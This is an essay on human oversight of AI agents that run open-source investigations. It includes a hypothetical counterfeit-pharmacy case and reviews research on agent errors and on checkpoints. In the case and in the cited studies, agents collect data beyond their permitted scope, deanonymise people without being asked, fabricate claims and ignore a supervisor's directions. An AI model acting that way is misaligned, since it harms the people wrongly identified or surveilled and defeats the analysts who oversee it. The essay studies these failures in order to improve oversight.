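# Human oversight of AI agents that carry out open-source investigations

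## What an OSINT agent decides and what an analyst could check

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information to answer a stated question. This definition follows the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2024–2026 strategy, *The INT of First Resort*, which ties OSINT to a specific priority, requirement or gap. Saved web pages therefore become OSINT only when someone uses them to answer a question. Intelligence services, police forces, corporate security teams and journalists all do this work.

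An investigator collects material, processes it into a form she can search and compare, analyses it, verifies the result against other sources, writes a report and sends it to whoever has to act. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 74 studies, describes much the same cycle and finds that researchers have worked far more on collection and analysis than on verification. Older software was predictable and inflexible, and each tool handled one stage. For example, a scraper fetched pages and a classifier sorted them by keyword.

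An OSINT agent is a language model that plans an investigation, calls search and lookup tools, reads the results and decides the next step. Human oversight means a person can see those decisions and stop or correct them, or at least keep a wrong answer from going out. Whether an analyst can do this, and how anyone would know she does it well, depends on what the agent decides.

### The loop of thought, action and observation

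OSINT agents generally run on a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model writes a short piece of reasoning (a thought), calls a tool (an action), receives the tool's output (an observation) and starts again. At step *t*, it chooses its next action aₜ based on the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which is everything it has observed and done so far. *ReAct*'s change was to count thoughts as actions too, although they only add to the context and don't affect the outside world.

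The agent's context is the difficult part for anyone checking its work, because a misreading at step three is still there at step thirty, along with any text that a stranger published to mislead.

In the 2022 experiments on answering questions and checking facts, the agent could only search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. Present-day OSINT agents can call domain lookups, malware databases, dark-web crawlers and services that scan the internet for exposed machines. *A Framework for Embedding Generative and Agentic AI in Open Source Intelligence*, by Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, describes an earlier design that let the agent choose which sources to query, which tools to use and in what order, and when to pass a finding to a person.

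A fixed scraper has no such choices. It follows its programmer's instructions to fetch a domain record, copy the owner field and move on to the next domain, and if the field is blank it returns a blank. A single chatbot query also lacks the loop. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, contrasts the loop with single-pass prompting, where all the reasoning comes before any action, so a surprising result cannot redirect it. *Building effective agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates "workflows", in which programmers set the path in code, from "agents", in which the model directs its own process. Anthropic chose agents for research. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains that nobody can write down the path beforehand, because the leads only emerge along the way. For the same reason, an analyst cannot approve the full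 list of steps in advance, because it does not exist yet.

### Who runs the shop?

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a medicines regulator suspects a web shop of selling counterfeit heart tablets and asks an OSINT agent who runs it. Her office permits the use of public records and public posts. It forbids contacting the seller, logging in anywhere under a false name, and collecting material on a suspect's relatives.

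Hindustan Times' *US seizes over 200 website domains linked to India-based illegal drug syndicate* reported in February 2026 on similar pharmacy sites, which claimed to be based in the United States and approved by its drug regulator. According to *Rogue Rx Activity Report Disrupting Illegal Online Pharmacies 2022* (2022), from NABP, the US association of pharmacy boards, most illegal online pharmacies belong to networks that keep thousands of domain names as backups. The shop's claims about itself are therefore weak evidence, and the shop is probably one of many. Each of the agent's steps below involves at least one decision.

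1. **The question.** "Who runs it" could mean the owner of the domain name, the company that takes the money or the person who posts the parcels. The agent settles on the domain's owner.
2. **The domain record.** The registrar has masked the owner's name, a limit that Palmieri and colleagues list for this kind of lookup. The agent turns to an archive of older records and finds an e-mail address from 2023. It also finds an earlier owner, and discards him as unrelated.
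3. **The sister sites.** The same address appears in the records of forty other domains. The agent opens five.
4. **The social accounts.** The first part of the address matches user names on two platforms. One account advertises tablets and the other posts football results. The agent keeps the first and treats its holder as the owner of the e-mail address.
5. **The company registers.** The shop's terms of sale name a company, and both the English and the Cypriot registers hold a company of that name. The agent takes the English one, because the shop's contact page gives a London address.
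6. **The director.** The English company has a single director. His name resembles the display name on the social account, and a forum post calls him the shop's owner. The agent concludes that director and account holder are the same man.
7. **The stop.** After thirty-one tool calls the agent judges that it has enough. It has not opened the Cypriot company's filings.
8. **The report.** The agent writes that the director operates the shop, attaches four citations and leaves out the Cypriot company.

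### Three kinds of decision

Most of the agent's work here was collection. A collection decision is the agent's choice of what to search, open, keep, discard or stop looking for. Examples are opening five of the forty sister sites and stopping at thirty-one calls. Few of these decisions appear in the report. It lists what the agent used, so an analyst reading it can't tell whether the agent searched a register and found nothing or never opened it.

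Source attribution is the link between a claim in a report and the source said to support it. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes a US standard, ICS 206-01, that tightens the rules for how intelligence analysts cite public and commercial information. In the AI research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent finished its research before a separate citation agent searched the documents for passages that matched the claims in the report. A citation added this way points to support for a claim, but not necessarily to the page that led the agent to make it.

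Identity attribution is the judgement that a particular person, group or state is behind an account, asset or act. The shop case contains three such judgements before the final one: that the account holder owns the e-mail address, that the English company is the shop's company, and that the director is the account holder. If each is 90 per cent likely to be right, independently of the others, there is about a 73 per cent chance that all three are right. Readers can't work this out from a report that gives only the conclusion.

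Human investigators also face the gap between a record and an identity. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site on computer crime, looked into an online marketplace whose domain had ended up among seized sites. It followed records from the trademark register to a named man in Karachi, whose name also appeared in the domain registration, and then to a company he directed. The trademark register establishes who owns the mark, but someone still has to judge who runs the site day to day.

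Agents make such judgements quite well but still get a fair number wrong. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers from their profiles and asked a web-searching agent to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86 (the published counts fall one short of the total), so about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were easier than most, but expect the rate of wrong guesses to hold for harder ones. If it does, and the agent named only 75 of 338 harder profiles correctly, it would still name about 25 wrongly, and one name in four would be wrong. A seller with a masked domain record seems closer to that case than to a forum user with a LinkedIn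 link.

(The trade also speaks of "managed attribution", which means hiding the investigator's own identity from the sites that she visits. That is a different matter from both source attribution and identity attribution.)

### What can go wrong, and what the report shows of it

Six errors can arise on the way to the director's name. Some leave a mark in the finished report and others leave none.

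| Error | In the shop case | What the finished report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a statement that no source supports | The report gives a founding year for the shop that appears in no source | A missing citation, or a citation that looks sound until the analyst opens it |
| A citation that does not support its claim | The report cites the company register for the director's e-mail address, which the register does not hold | The mismatch, once the analyst opens the register |
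| Wrong identity | The director and the account holder are two men with similar names | A name with accurate citations, and no rejected candidates |
| Missed source | The Cypriot filings name somebody else | Nothing |
| Planted source | A rival seller wrote the forum post about the director | An accurate citation of a false page |
| Collection outside the permitted scope | The agent looked through the photographs of the director's sister | Nothing, unless the agent used what it found |

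Opening every citation is tedious, but it deals with the first two rows. An analyst who checks only whether the conclusion is right will miss any invented step behind a correct answer. Yao and colleagues read fifty of their agent's correct answers by hand and found invented reasoning or facts in three of them (6 per cent). The model dates from 2022, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems.

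A wrong identity is harder to catch because every citation under it may be accurate. A detail that does not fit can expose the error, but the agent may have left that detail out. Lermen and colleagues faced this problem when they ran their agent on 33 interviews with scientists whose names they did not know. The agent proposed eleven identities. The researchers rejected two because the transcript contradicted the academic's profile in places, and they say they cannot fully verify the other nine. They could find the contradictions because they had the transcripts. To make the same check, the regulator's analyst would need the social account, the filings and the details of the football fan whom the agent discarded.

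An agent can miss good sources because its search returns nothing useful or because it returns many poor results. The first problem accounted for 23 per cent of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined. Human testers at Anthropic noticed the second when early versions of the research agent kept choosing content farms, sites built to rank high in search engines, over more authoritative pages further down the results. A report built on content farms can have as many citations as one built on better sources. The engineers added guidance on source quality to the agent's instructions, which helped.

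Clicking through to a planted source won't expose it, since the page exists and does support the claim. Experience may not protect the analyst much either. In an experiment by Ranade and colleagues, described in a survey by Palmieri and colleagues, ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written fake threat reports to be genuine about as often as real ones. The sample was small, but the researchers generated the fakes with GPT-2, a weak model by present standards.

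### Before, during and after

An analyst can intervene at three moments, and they suit different errors.

Approval takes place before an action, at a checkpoint where the agent stops until a person approves, changes or rejects its work. The regulator could place one before every search for a named person's social accounts. Prior approval is especially important for collection outside the permitted scope, because the analyst can delete the copies of the sister's photographs and record the breach, but she cannot undo the fact that the agent looked through them. A checkpoint differs from an arrangement in which the agent escalates whatever it rates as important. In the 2025 design by Palmieri and colleagues, the planning module escalates high-priority findings to a person when necessary, so the agent also decides whether the person gets a chance to object. In the shop case, an agent that saw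 no difficulty in the two companies would have had no reason to escalate the matter to the analyst.

To monitor an agent, the analyst watches its steps as they appear and interrupts when it heads the wrong way, for instance when it picks the English company based on a contact page. This is feasible with one agent that makes one call at a time. Anthropic's research system started three to five subagents in parallel, each of which used three or more tools at once, so at least nine lookups could be running together. Nobody reads nine sets of results as they arrive, so a person who monitors such a system either samples the results or waits for software to raise an alarm.

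After an investigation, an analyst can check only what her records cover. With the report alone, she can check the citations. With a source trail (the stored record of queries, tools, pages and steps that lets a person retrace how a claim was reached), she can also see that the agent opened the sister's photographs but none of the thirty-five sister sites. Running the agent again is no substitute for the trail, because agents take different paths from the same prompt. When users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", Anthropic's engineers could not see why until they recorded every step. Even a complete trail contains only what the agent did. The analyst can see from it that the agent found a Cypriot company and never opened the filings. If the agent had never searched the Cypriot register, she would have to think of searching it herself.

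At any of these moments the analyst may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The regulator's analyst does so if she approves the director's name because the report is fluent and has four citations that she has not opened.

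## What published systems have and have not tested

Nobody seems to have measured how often analysts catch an OSINT agent's mistakes. The main evidence for this is a July 2026 survey manuscript by Palmieri and colleagues. Four of the 74 items in it present agentic OSINT systems, and none of the four includes a test of whether human oversight works. The researchers still recommend that analysts review an agent's work at set checkpoints, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from other findings, since nobody has tried the arrangement and measured the result.

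### Who chose the papers, and how

The reliability of a claim that nobody has done something depends on the search behind it. Palmieri and colleagues began with a collection of papers in twelve thematic folders, then searched several databases in the first half of 2026 and followed citations in both directions. They selected papers by expert judgement and don't report how many results the searches returned, so nobody can repeat the search exactly. They also leave out the precise search dates, though they offer, in a note still in the manuscript, to add them if a reviewer asks. One person selected and coded all the papers, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have disagreed.

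The figure of 74 overstates the number of relevant papers. Fourteen items are on subjects unrelated to OSINT, such as quantum computing, surgery and drug discovery. Eight more are general background on language models, and four are peripheral or excluded. The researchers coded the remaining 48 papers on 21 points, including whether the paper measured fabrication. Even these 48 include one paper on a tool that writes software documentation and another on vehicle security, both of which the researchers found in the wrong folders.

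The search terms are a bigger problem for the finding on oversight. They include hallucination, fine-tuning, the dark web and ethics, but not oversight, human review or automation bias, and none of the twelve folders is for human review. The search might have found a trial of analyst review under "evaluation", but it could easily have missed one by human-factors researchers using different terms.

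The survey also shows signs of haste. The text credits a study of election disinformation to Almutairi and colleagues, but the reference list has Tseng and Shan under the same number. Two other papers have the same kind of mismatch. These errors don't affect the finding on oversight, but they are a reason to treat the survey's counts as approximate.

The survey is good evidence that none of the four agentic papers tests oversight. It is plausible that nobody else has tested it either, but a single overlooked paper would disprove that.

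### Fourteen papers on collection, four on review

Palmieri and colleagues sorted the papers by the stage of OSINT work that each mainly addresses, and a paper can count under more than one stage. Collection has fourteen papers, and analysis has twelve. Processing and verification have six each, and reporting has five. Enrichment (adding context to the names and links that software has extracted), decision support and human review have four each, and dissemination has two.

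These counts are approximate. The survey lists the fourteen collection papers twice, and the two lists differ by one paper. Another paper, on both lists, is, judging by its title, about identifying which language model wrote a text. Still, a few corrections would not close the gap between fourteen and four.

People have a role in all four papers on human review, but according to the survey, none of the studies counted how many of an agent's errors those people found. *OSINT Clinic* (Mukhopadhyay and Luther, 2024) proposes checkpoints but does not test whether analysts catch errors at them. For *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on the three stages of threat analysts' work, experts judged reports that models had written. Rheault and colleagues designed a collection system under the supervision of a research-ethics board. Srikanth and colleagues studied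 how usable ten security professionals found language models, and the professionals rated their own familiarity with such models at a median of 2 out of 5.

The researchers also marked nine areas of OSINT work according to whether anyone had proposed human oversight there and whether anyone had evaluated it.

| Area of work | Oversight proposed | Oversight evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and finding sources | In part | No |
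| Extraction and summarising | No | No |
| Verification and fact-checking | In part | No |
| Cyber threat intelligence | Yes | In part |
| Social media | No | No |
| Dark web and specialised sources | No | No |
| Reporting and decision support | In part | In part |
| Collaboration between people and AI | Yes | In part |
| Cyber investigation and forensics | Yes | No |

Their summary line lists five of nine areas as having proposed oversight, but the rows show three areas with a full proposal and three with a partial one. The total should be three or six, depending on whether partial proposals count.

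The right-hand column matters more, but it is weaker than it looks. Its three partial marks seem to rest on the expert judgements in *CyberThreat-Eval* and the usability study by Srikanth and colleagues. When an expert grades a model's report, the grade measures the model. To measure the expert, someone has to know beforehand which statements in the report are wrong and then check which ones the expert finds.

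Researchers have measured some individual steps of the work more carefully. Palmieri and colleagues describe a study in which Shafee and colleagues tested seven chatbots on Twitter posts about computer security. GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.94 at deciding whether a post was relevant. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are relevant with the share of relevant posts that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The chatbots did much worse at extracting names, such as those of malware families, scoring about 25 per cent below specialised models. An analyst working from the extracted list would not notice a missing name unless she went back to the posts.

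### The four agentic systems

Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave a language model search tools and scored it on a private set of tasks. The survey credits them with the first formal evaluation framework for OSINT agents. Later groups used neither their measures nor one another's, so nobody can say which of these systems works best, with or without an analyst.

*OSINT Clinic* is the second of the four. The third, by Shen and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2024), has the most parts. Palmieri and colleagues describe an agent that crawls both the ordinary and dark web, keeps a record of earlier steps and reviews its own output before finishing. It also saves the people, companies, domains and software flaws it finds in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. The graph carries over from one investigation to the next.

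Shen and colleagues report no metrics, including none for how accurately the agent extracts names, how much of the graph is correct, or how often the self-review helps. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The survey contains no sign of human oversight.

The lack of published error rates is more worrying because the graph carries over from one investigation to the next. Suppose the medicines regulator's agent had saved a link between the company director and the football fan's account. The next investigation would start with that link as a known fact, and its analyst might never see the evidence behind it. If she knew the graph's error rate, she could judge how suspicious to be of the link.

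The fourth system is the 2025 framework by Palmieri and colleagues, which the survey describes as the central paper of the collection. Three of the survey's six authors, including the lead author, co-wrote the framework paper. The survey's conflict-of-interest statement declares no conflicts, and its long list of limitations doesn't mention the overlap.

In the framework paper, Palmieri and colleagues list three safeguards: bias detection, logs for transparency, and "human-in-the-loop validation", meaning that a person checks the output before anyone relies on it. In the design section, they say there are six components but describe only five, and the safeguards are not among them. That section includes a human reviewer only at the escalation step.

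The analyst appears once more at the end of the paper's one-paragraph worked example, a search for missing persons. The system simulates the collection of social media posts, open databases and dark-web chatter. It then extracts names, judges credibility, works through possible scenarios and passes the credible findings to the analyst. According to the abstract, the system has better coverage, accuracy and speed than conventional methods. But the paper doesn't give the number of cases, describe the method used for comparison, or report a figure for any of the three improvements. It lists benchmarking against existing tools as future work. It is hard to tell what the researchers ran, but they did not test the analyst's review.

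The analyst in the example receives only findings that the system has rated credible, so she can't recover a genuine sighting that it wrongly dismissed. Such a test would probably miss this flaw unless someone also checked a sample of the dismissed findings.

The survey also describes this system more favorably than the paper does. In the survey, Palmieri and colleagues present it as a ReAct agent with task-level performance figures, which they mark as unverified in one table. The version of the paper that London Metropolitan University hosts has no such figures and doesn't mention ReAct, though the published conference version may differ. Either way, the survey alone is not enough to establish what this system achieved.

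The overlap in authors probably does not also undermine the finding that nobody had tested the framework's oversight, because researchers who wanted to promote their own framework would be unlikely to invent a criticism of it.

The count of four agentic papers is debatable. Su (2025), also in the collection, has "AI agent" in its title but no empirical evaluation. The paper that the reference list credits to Tseng and Shan has "LLM agent" in its title, but the survey treats it as a study of a fine-tuned classifier. If it does describe an agent, the count rises to five, and someone would need to check whether it includes any human review.

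Nobody tested the systems on sources meant to deceive them, either. Palmieri and colleagues note that their framework and the system by Shen and colleagues both treat every input as genuine. They contrast this with a study by Niu and colleagues, which found that about 9 per cent of 1.96 million tweets from 48 specialist OSINT communities were misinformation. A test of human review on these agents as they stand would provide little evidence about how well it catches planted sources.

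### One fabrication rate, from a bachelor's thesis

More than twenty papers in the survey name fabrication as a serious concern, but only one measured how often it happens in an OSINT system working on OSINT material. *The impact of artificial intelligence on OSINT technologies* (Allam, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Luiss Guido Carli, a university in Rome, put the rate at 4 per cent. The thesis has not been peer reviewed, and nobody has repeated the work.

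The system uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software looks through a store of documents for the passages that best fit a question, and the model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by now an old one) writes its answer from those passages. Each claim should then lead back to a document. Palmieri and colleagues give six results:

- On average, 83 per cent of the top five passages were relevant.
- The mean reciprocal rank was 0.76. A question scores 1 if the first relevant passage comes top of the list, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if third, and so on.
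- Factual accuracy was 92 per cent.
- Citation accuracy was 96 per cent.
- The system completed 89 per cent of its tasks, so it failed on about one in nine.
- The fabrication rate was 4 per cent.

The survey doesn't give the denominators, so the figures are hard to interpret. The 4 per cent fabrication rate and the 96 per cent citation accuracy add up to exactly 100 per cent, so they could be the same count reported twice. If the 92 per cent accuracy figure covers the same statements, 8 per cent of them were wrong, which is double the fabrication rate. The other errors, which an analyst also needs to catch, could come from misread or outdated sources, for example.

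It is also unclear how many statements the 4 per cent figure is based on. If Allam found 2 fabrications among 50 statements, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. With 20 among 500, it would run from about 2.5 to 6 per cent. The test material is private, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to find out.

Palmieri and colleagues fairly warn that the figure could be higher on the open web, which is harder to work with than a tidy private collection of documents. But they call the figure a floor, and one measurement of one model doesn't establish that, because a better model might well fabricate less on the same documents.

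A fabrication rate describes the output before an analyst has read it, so even a perfect measurement would not show how well review works. If 40 of 1,000 statements are fabricated, a reviewer who catches nine in ten lets 4 through, while one who catches one in ten lets 36 through. Allam's result is equally compatible with both. A low fabrication rate might make reviewers worse, because someone who has opened twenty sound citations in a row may not check the next one.

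The figure also covers only some of the errors that matter. Palmieri and colleagues class Allam's system as retrieval from a knowledge base rather than as agentic. A system that answers from a fixed store doesn't decide which company register to open or when to stop looking, so the figure doesn't cover mistakes in those decisions. Identifying the wrong man, as in the pharmacy case, wouldn't count as a fabrication either.

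### Tests outside the survey

As of early October 2026, no later study appears to have tested analysts' review of an OSINT agent. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because new preprints appear so quickly. The closest studies either test agents without an analyst or include an analyst but don't measure the analyst's work.

Two tests of agents from early 2026 are missing from the survey, although they came out during its search period. One is the experiment by Lermen and colleagues on Hacker News users. The other, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents could identify people by combining details that identify nobody on their own. It used data from the Netflix Prize, a contest for which the company released film ratings without customers' names. In the setting with the least information, agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities,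 compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method.

Both groups could score the agents' answers against known identities. Testing human review requires known answers, which most OSINT work lacks. The groups seem to have scored the answers without having an analyst review them first, so their tests measure how often a reviewer would face a wrong name but not how often she would spot it.

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, *InferLink*, in which they varied how the task was worded. Agents linked records to individuals even when they weren't asked to identify anyone, though they did so more often when asked. The regulator's rule that an analyst must approve any search for a named person's accounts could therefore apply too late, because an agent might start with a harmless request to summarise the sister sites and work out a name along the way.

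*Teaming up with information agents* (2021), which predates language-model agents, describes a tool in which people and software agents gather information from several sources to find the most likely of several hypotheses. The agents can work alone or with a person. When they work alone, nobody can correct their mistakes, control which sources they open (some of them sensitive), or use experience to point them in a better direction. The researchers planned to compare different ways of dividing the work and measure which did best. The newer OSINT agents lack such a comparison.

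Journalists have gone further in practice. In the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*, members of the team describe Haystack, which they used to investigate Russian nationalist groups. It gathered 10,000 social media posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments of them, such as whether a post described a raid on migrants.

A reporter gives instructions at every stage and decides which posts the agents assess and how many. The team had considered having the agents collect, assess and analyse posts from a single complex prompt, but found that the reporter's input made the models less likely to guess or stray from the task. They also kept checking the output and rewording the questions. At first the model could answer "definitely", "probably", "probably not" or "definitely not". The leads became more precise when the team limited the choices to "yes",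 "no" and "not sure".

This is useful evidence that people can supervise such a system during a real investigation, though Haystack follows a few well-defined paths and has less freedom than the agent in the pharmacy case. The team gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much the reporters' input helped.

As a final check, team members reviewed by hand the evidence for the hundreds of leads Haystack produced. This should remove posts that the model had wrongly flagged, but it would not recover a post about a raid that the model had marked "no". The team also examined some of the model's assessments and reasoning during the work, but doesn't report how many "no" answers that included. This affects the published findings as well as the leads. The team concluded that one group, Russkaya Obshina, appeared to be the most active on the ground. If the model missed more raids by groups that write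 in euphemisms, differences in wording could partly explain why Russkaya Obshina appeared more active than the others. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the posts marked "no" from each group.

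## The case for approval at fixed stages

The main argument for checkpoints is that an early mistake stays in the agent's context and affects every later step. In the pharmacy case, the agent uses a matching user name from step four to help identify the director at step six, and it ends up naming a man, with four citations, on the basis of a guess.

A bad guess can also do harm before anyone reads the report. The agent looked through photographs of the director's sister because it had settled on the director. If the analyst had rejected the link to him earlier, the agent would have had no reason to open them.

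Wrong findings also spread between people. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. When those analysts share their work, their colleagues receive a coherent explanation that may be wrong.

Early review doesn't necessarily make the final answer more accurate. In the pharmacy case, each of the three identity judgements is 90 per cent likely to be right, so without review all three are right about 73 per cent of the time. If the analyst checks each judgement as the agent makes it and corrects half the errors, each is 95 per cent likely to be right, and all three are right about 86 per cent of the time. If she instead reviews only finished reports and corrects half of the wrong ones, the result is also about 86 per cent.

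Checkpoints therefore improve accuracy only if the analyst spots errors more easily along the way than at the end. This is plausible, because at a checkpoint she considers one question and sees both candidates, while the report names only the one the agent chose. But the assumption needs testing. The other benefits don't depend on it. Even if she catches the same share of errors either way, catching them earlier saves work and keeps the agent from investigating people it shouldn't.

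### Someone has to answer for the result

The second argument is about responsibility. *AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 article in *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they have an intelligence service observe and interpret for them.

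An analyst who uses an OSINT agent in turn delegates work to software. The official who receives the report can't check it and assumes that the analyst did. When the analyst approves the match between the director and the account, she takes responsibility for that claim, and the office has a record of who accepted it and on what evidence. In War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer*, a former staff officer at the White House and the Pentagon argues that agencies can automate much of their paperwork, but that they would lose the "chain of human accountability" if they automated too much.

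An analyst's approval is worth little if she couldn't have seen the problem. If she approves the English company without learning that the agent also found a Cypriot one, she takes the blame for a choice she never knew about.

US intelligence officials say that people will stay in charge, though they are vague about where in the process. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced AI "coworkers" that would help to draft key judgements but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that humans would still be involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that Ellis said they would keep making the important decisions. But the assistants would also verify findings, so an analyst might end up approving a draft that AI had both written and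 checked.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a CIA report that AI wrote with no human involvement. The CIA expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents within ten years, according to the trade site ExecutiveBiz.

Officials are also in a hurry to adopt AI. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said in June 2026 that the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Eric Miller, an OSINT adviser at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wants AI to help sift what could be tens of millions of items. He said that reports would also have to go out through an automated process, because there would be more of them.

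Everyone can agree that a person should make the important decisions, but these statements of intent don't settle which decisions those are. Discarding a domain's earlier owner, for example, is not obviously important, though it could be in the pharmacy case.

### Seven stops in the shop case

A designer can attach checkpoints to kinds of decision that nearly every open-source investigation contains, but not to step numbers, because the agent chooses its own steps. The regulator might require the agent to stop for approval at five such points.

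| Before the agent… | The analyst sees | She could |
|---|---|---|
| starts collecting | Three readings of "who runs it", the one the agent chose, and the sources it plans to search | Ask who takes the money as well as who owns the domain |
| searches a person's accounts | The 2023 e-mail address, the record it came from, and the earlier owner with the reason for discarding him | Keep the earlier owner as a candidate, or refuse the search |
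| treats two records as one person or company | Both candidates side by side, with the details for and against each | Leave the match open, or send the agent to the Cypriot filings |
| stops looking | The searches it ran, thirty-five unopened sister sites and the unopened filings | Order more work |
| releases the report | Each claim beside its supporting passage, and the candidates it rejected | Weaken "operates the shop" to what the records establish |

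The third kind of stop occurs three times, once for the e-mail address and the account, once for the company, and once for the director and the account holder. This brings the total to seven stops in an investigation with 31 tool calls. At five minutes each, they would take the analyst 35 minutes.

Some of these stops are easier to enforce than others. A search of someone's accounts is a tool call, so software can hold it until the analyst approves, and the same hold would protect the sister's photographs. But the agent can decide that two men are the same person without calling any tool. Ko and colleagues found that agents link records to individuals even when nobody asks them to.

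The designer could make the agent enter every proposed match in a form, along with the candidates it rejected, before the software unlocks the next tool. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is making a match. An agent that goes straight to the English register and takes the first company with the right name may not recognise that as a match, and so may enter nothing.

The analyst also depends on the agent for much of what she sees. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, an engineer at a company that sells AI systems to intelligence agencies, points out that an analyst who pastes part of a report into an AI tool knows what she left out, but her reviewer doesn't. He has a commercial interest, but he sensibly wants every handover to include the original question, the remaining gaps, the evidence for and against the judgement, and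 a record of what the AI proposed and the analyst accepted or rejected.

*Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the separate stages with a framework in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt to one another. An agency that worked this way would have to put pauses back in, or analysts would be approving findings that others had already received.

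### Six students and ChatGPT

Palmieri and colleagues, whose survey favours AI as an analyst's co-pilot, credit *OSINT Clinic* with a checkpoint architecture. In that paper, Mukhopadhyay and Luther studied how six undergraduates at a US university used generative AI while running investigations themselves. The paper proposes no checkpoint architecture and presents no OSINT agent, so the survey covers three agentic systems, not four.

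The study ran through the 2023–24 academic year. After three months of OSINT training, the students listed what they found difficult at each phase, from planning to presenting results. They had trouble staying within legal limits, choosing tools and finding a second source to confirm a fact about a small company. In three more workshops they tried ChatGPT on these problems, first version 3.5 without web access, then the paid version with browsing and image analysis. Two further sessions covered teamwork and leadership, and the students tried Team-GPT, a shared workspace for such models.

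The students then assessed the security of three small businesses, spending about two and a half weeks on each. ChatGPT helped them divide up the work, find tools, create templates, tidy their notes and draft recommendations. It was less useful for the investigation itself because its answers were too general, so the students spent most of their time using other tools, websites and social media.

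The students did catch some of ChatGPT's mistakes. In the earlier workshops, some of the tools it recommended were unavailable, and one student described having to research every suggestion by hand. But Mukhopadhyay and Luther didn't count the errors that students caught or missed. All three clients gave the assessments the highest possible ratings for value and usefulness. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a business that needs outsiders to find its weaknesses can't tell which ones they overlooked.

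Two of the findings are still relevant to checkpoints. Students assigned to lead a team found it overwhelming to get everyone started and keep track of all the information, and the students rated AI least useful for monitoring progress. They were novices, but they were keeping up with only a handful of classmates, and a team of agents works much faster.

The researchers also supplied a script that removed personal information from text before it went into ChatGPT, but nobody used it because it took extra effort to set up. Some students kept their prompts general instead, which protected the clients but may also explain some of the general answers. Analysts could easily leave a checkpoint unused too if they have to remember to switch it on.

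### Haystack and the 458 hours

BBC Eye's Haystack is better evidence for approval at fixed stages, because its agents did much of the work and reporters directed them. One agent fetched posts from Russian nationalist groups, another assessed the text and images, and another answered questions about the results. A supervisor agent passed tasks between them. At first the supervisor didn't reliably follow the reporter's directions, so the team gave it examples of correct behaviour and had the system ask a question whenever an instruction was unclear, according to the Reuters Institute article.

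Haystack's reporters had to choose the posts themselves before the work could continue, rather than just click "approve" at a checkpoint. The team preferred this to a more autonomous version. That preference is the best practical support for stage-by-stage control, but it is based on impressions, and some of the improvement in the leads came from the simpler labels.

The reporters also controlled individual assessments less closely than stages. Once they were satisfied with their early checks, they let Haystack collect and assess many more posts. In effect, they had approved a method, and Haystack then used it to make most of the judgements without them.

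Checking all 55,000 assessments by hand would probably have been impractical for the Haystack team. At an assumed 30 seconds each, one person would need about 458 hours, or roughly twelve weeks of full-time work, and 30 seconds may be too short for a Russian post full of euphemisms. Reading each of the 10,000 posts once and checking all its labels together would be faster, but at a minute per post it would still take 167 hours. The team built Haystack to avoid weeks or months of manual reading, so checking everything would defeat the purpose.

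Single investigations have the same problem once there are enough of them. If the regulator ran 200 cases a day like the web shop one, its analysts would have to handle 1,400 stops. At five minutes each, that would take about sixteen people all day.

Defenders of checkpoints can reply that people need to review only the leads, as the BBC team did, and a random sample of the rest. Reviewing a thousand assessments at 30 seconds each would take about eight hours, and a sample of that size gives a reasonable idea of how often the model is wrong. If many of the errors have the same cause, such as a slang word for migrants that the model misinterprets, the team can change the prompt and run the posts again.

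This is a good reply, but checking a sample measures the error rate without removing most of the errors. If 2 per cent of the 55,000 assessments are wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of the 1,100 errors and leave 1,080 uncorrected. That may be tolerable in a count of raids across Russia, but it may not be in identity attribution, where one wrong name can ruin somebody's life. A single error among the 55,000 has less than a 2 per cent chance of landing in the sample.

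A sample of assessments also can't include posts that Haystack never collected. The team began with a list of groups it wanted to investigate. If an important group was missing from the list, reading more assessments wouldn't have revealed it.

Reviewers could check the "not sure" answers first, which is more efficient than sampling at random, but they would also need a random sample to find wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence.

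### Approving by habit

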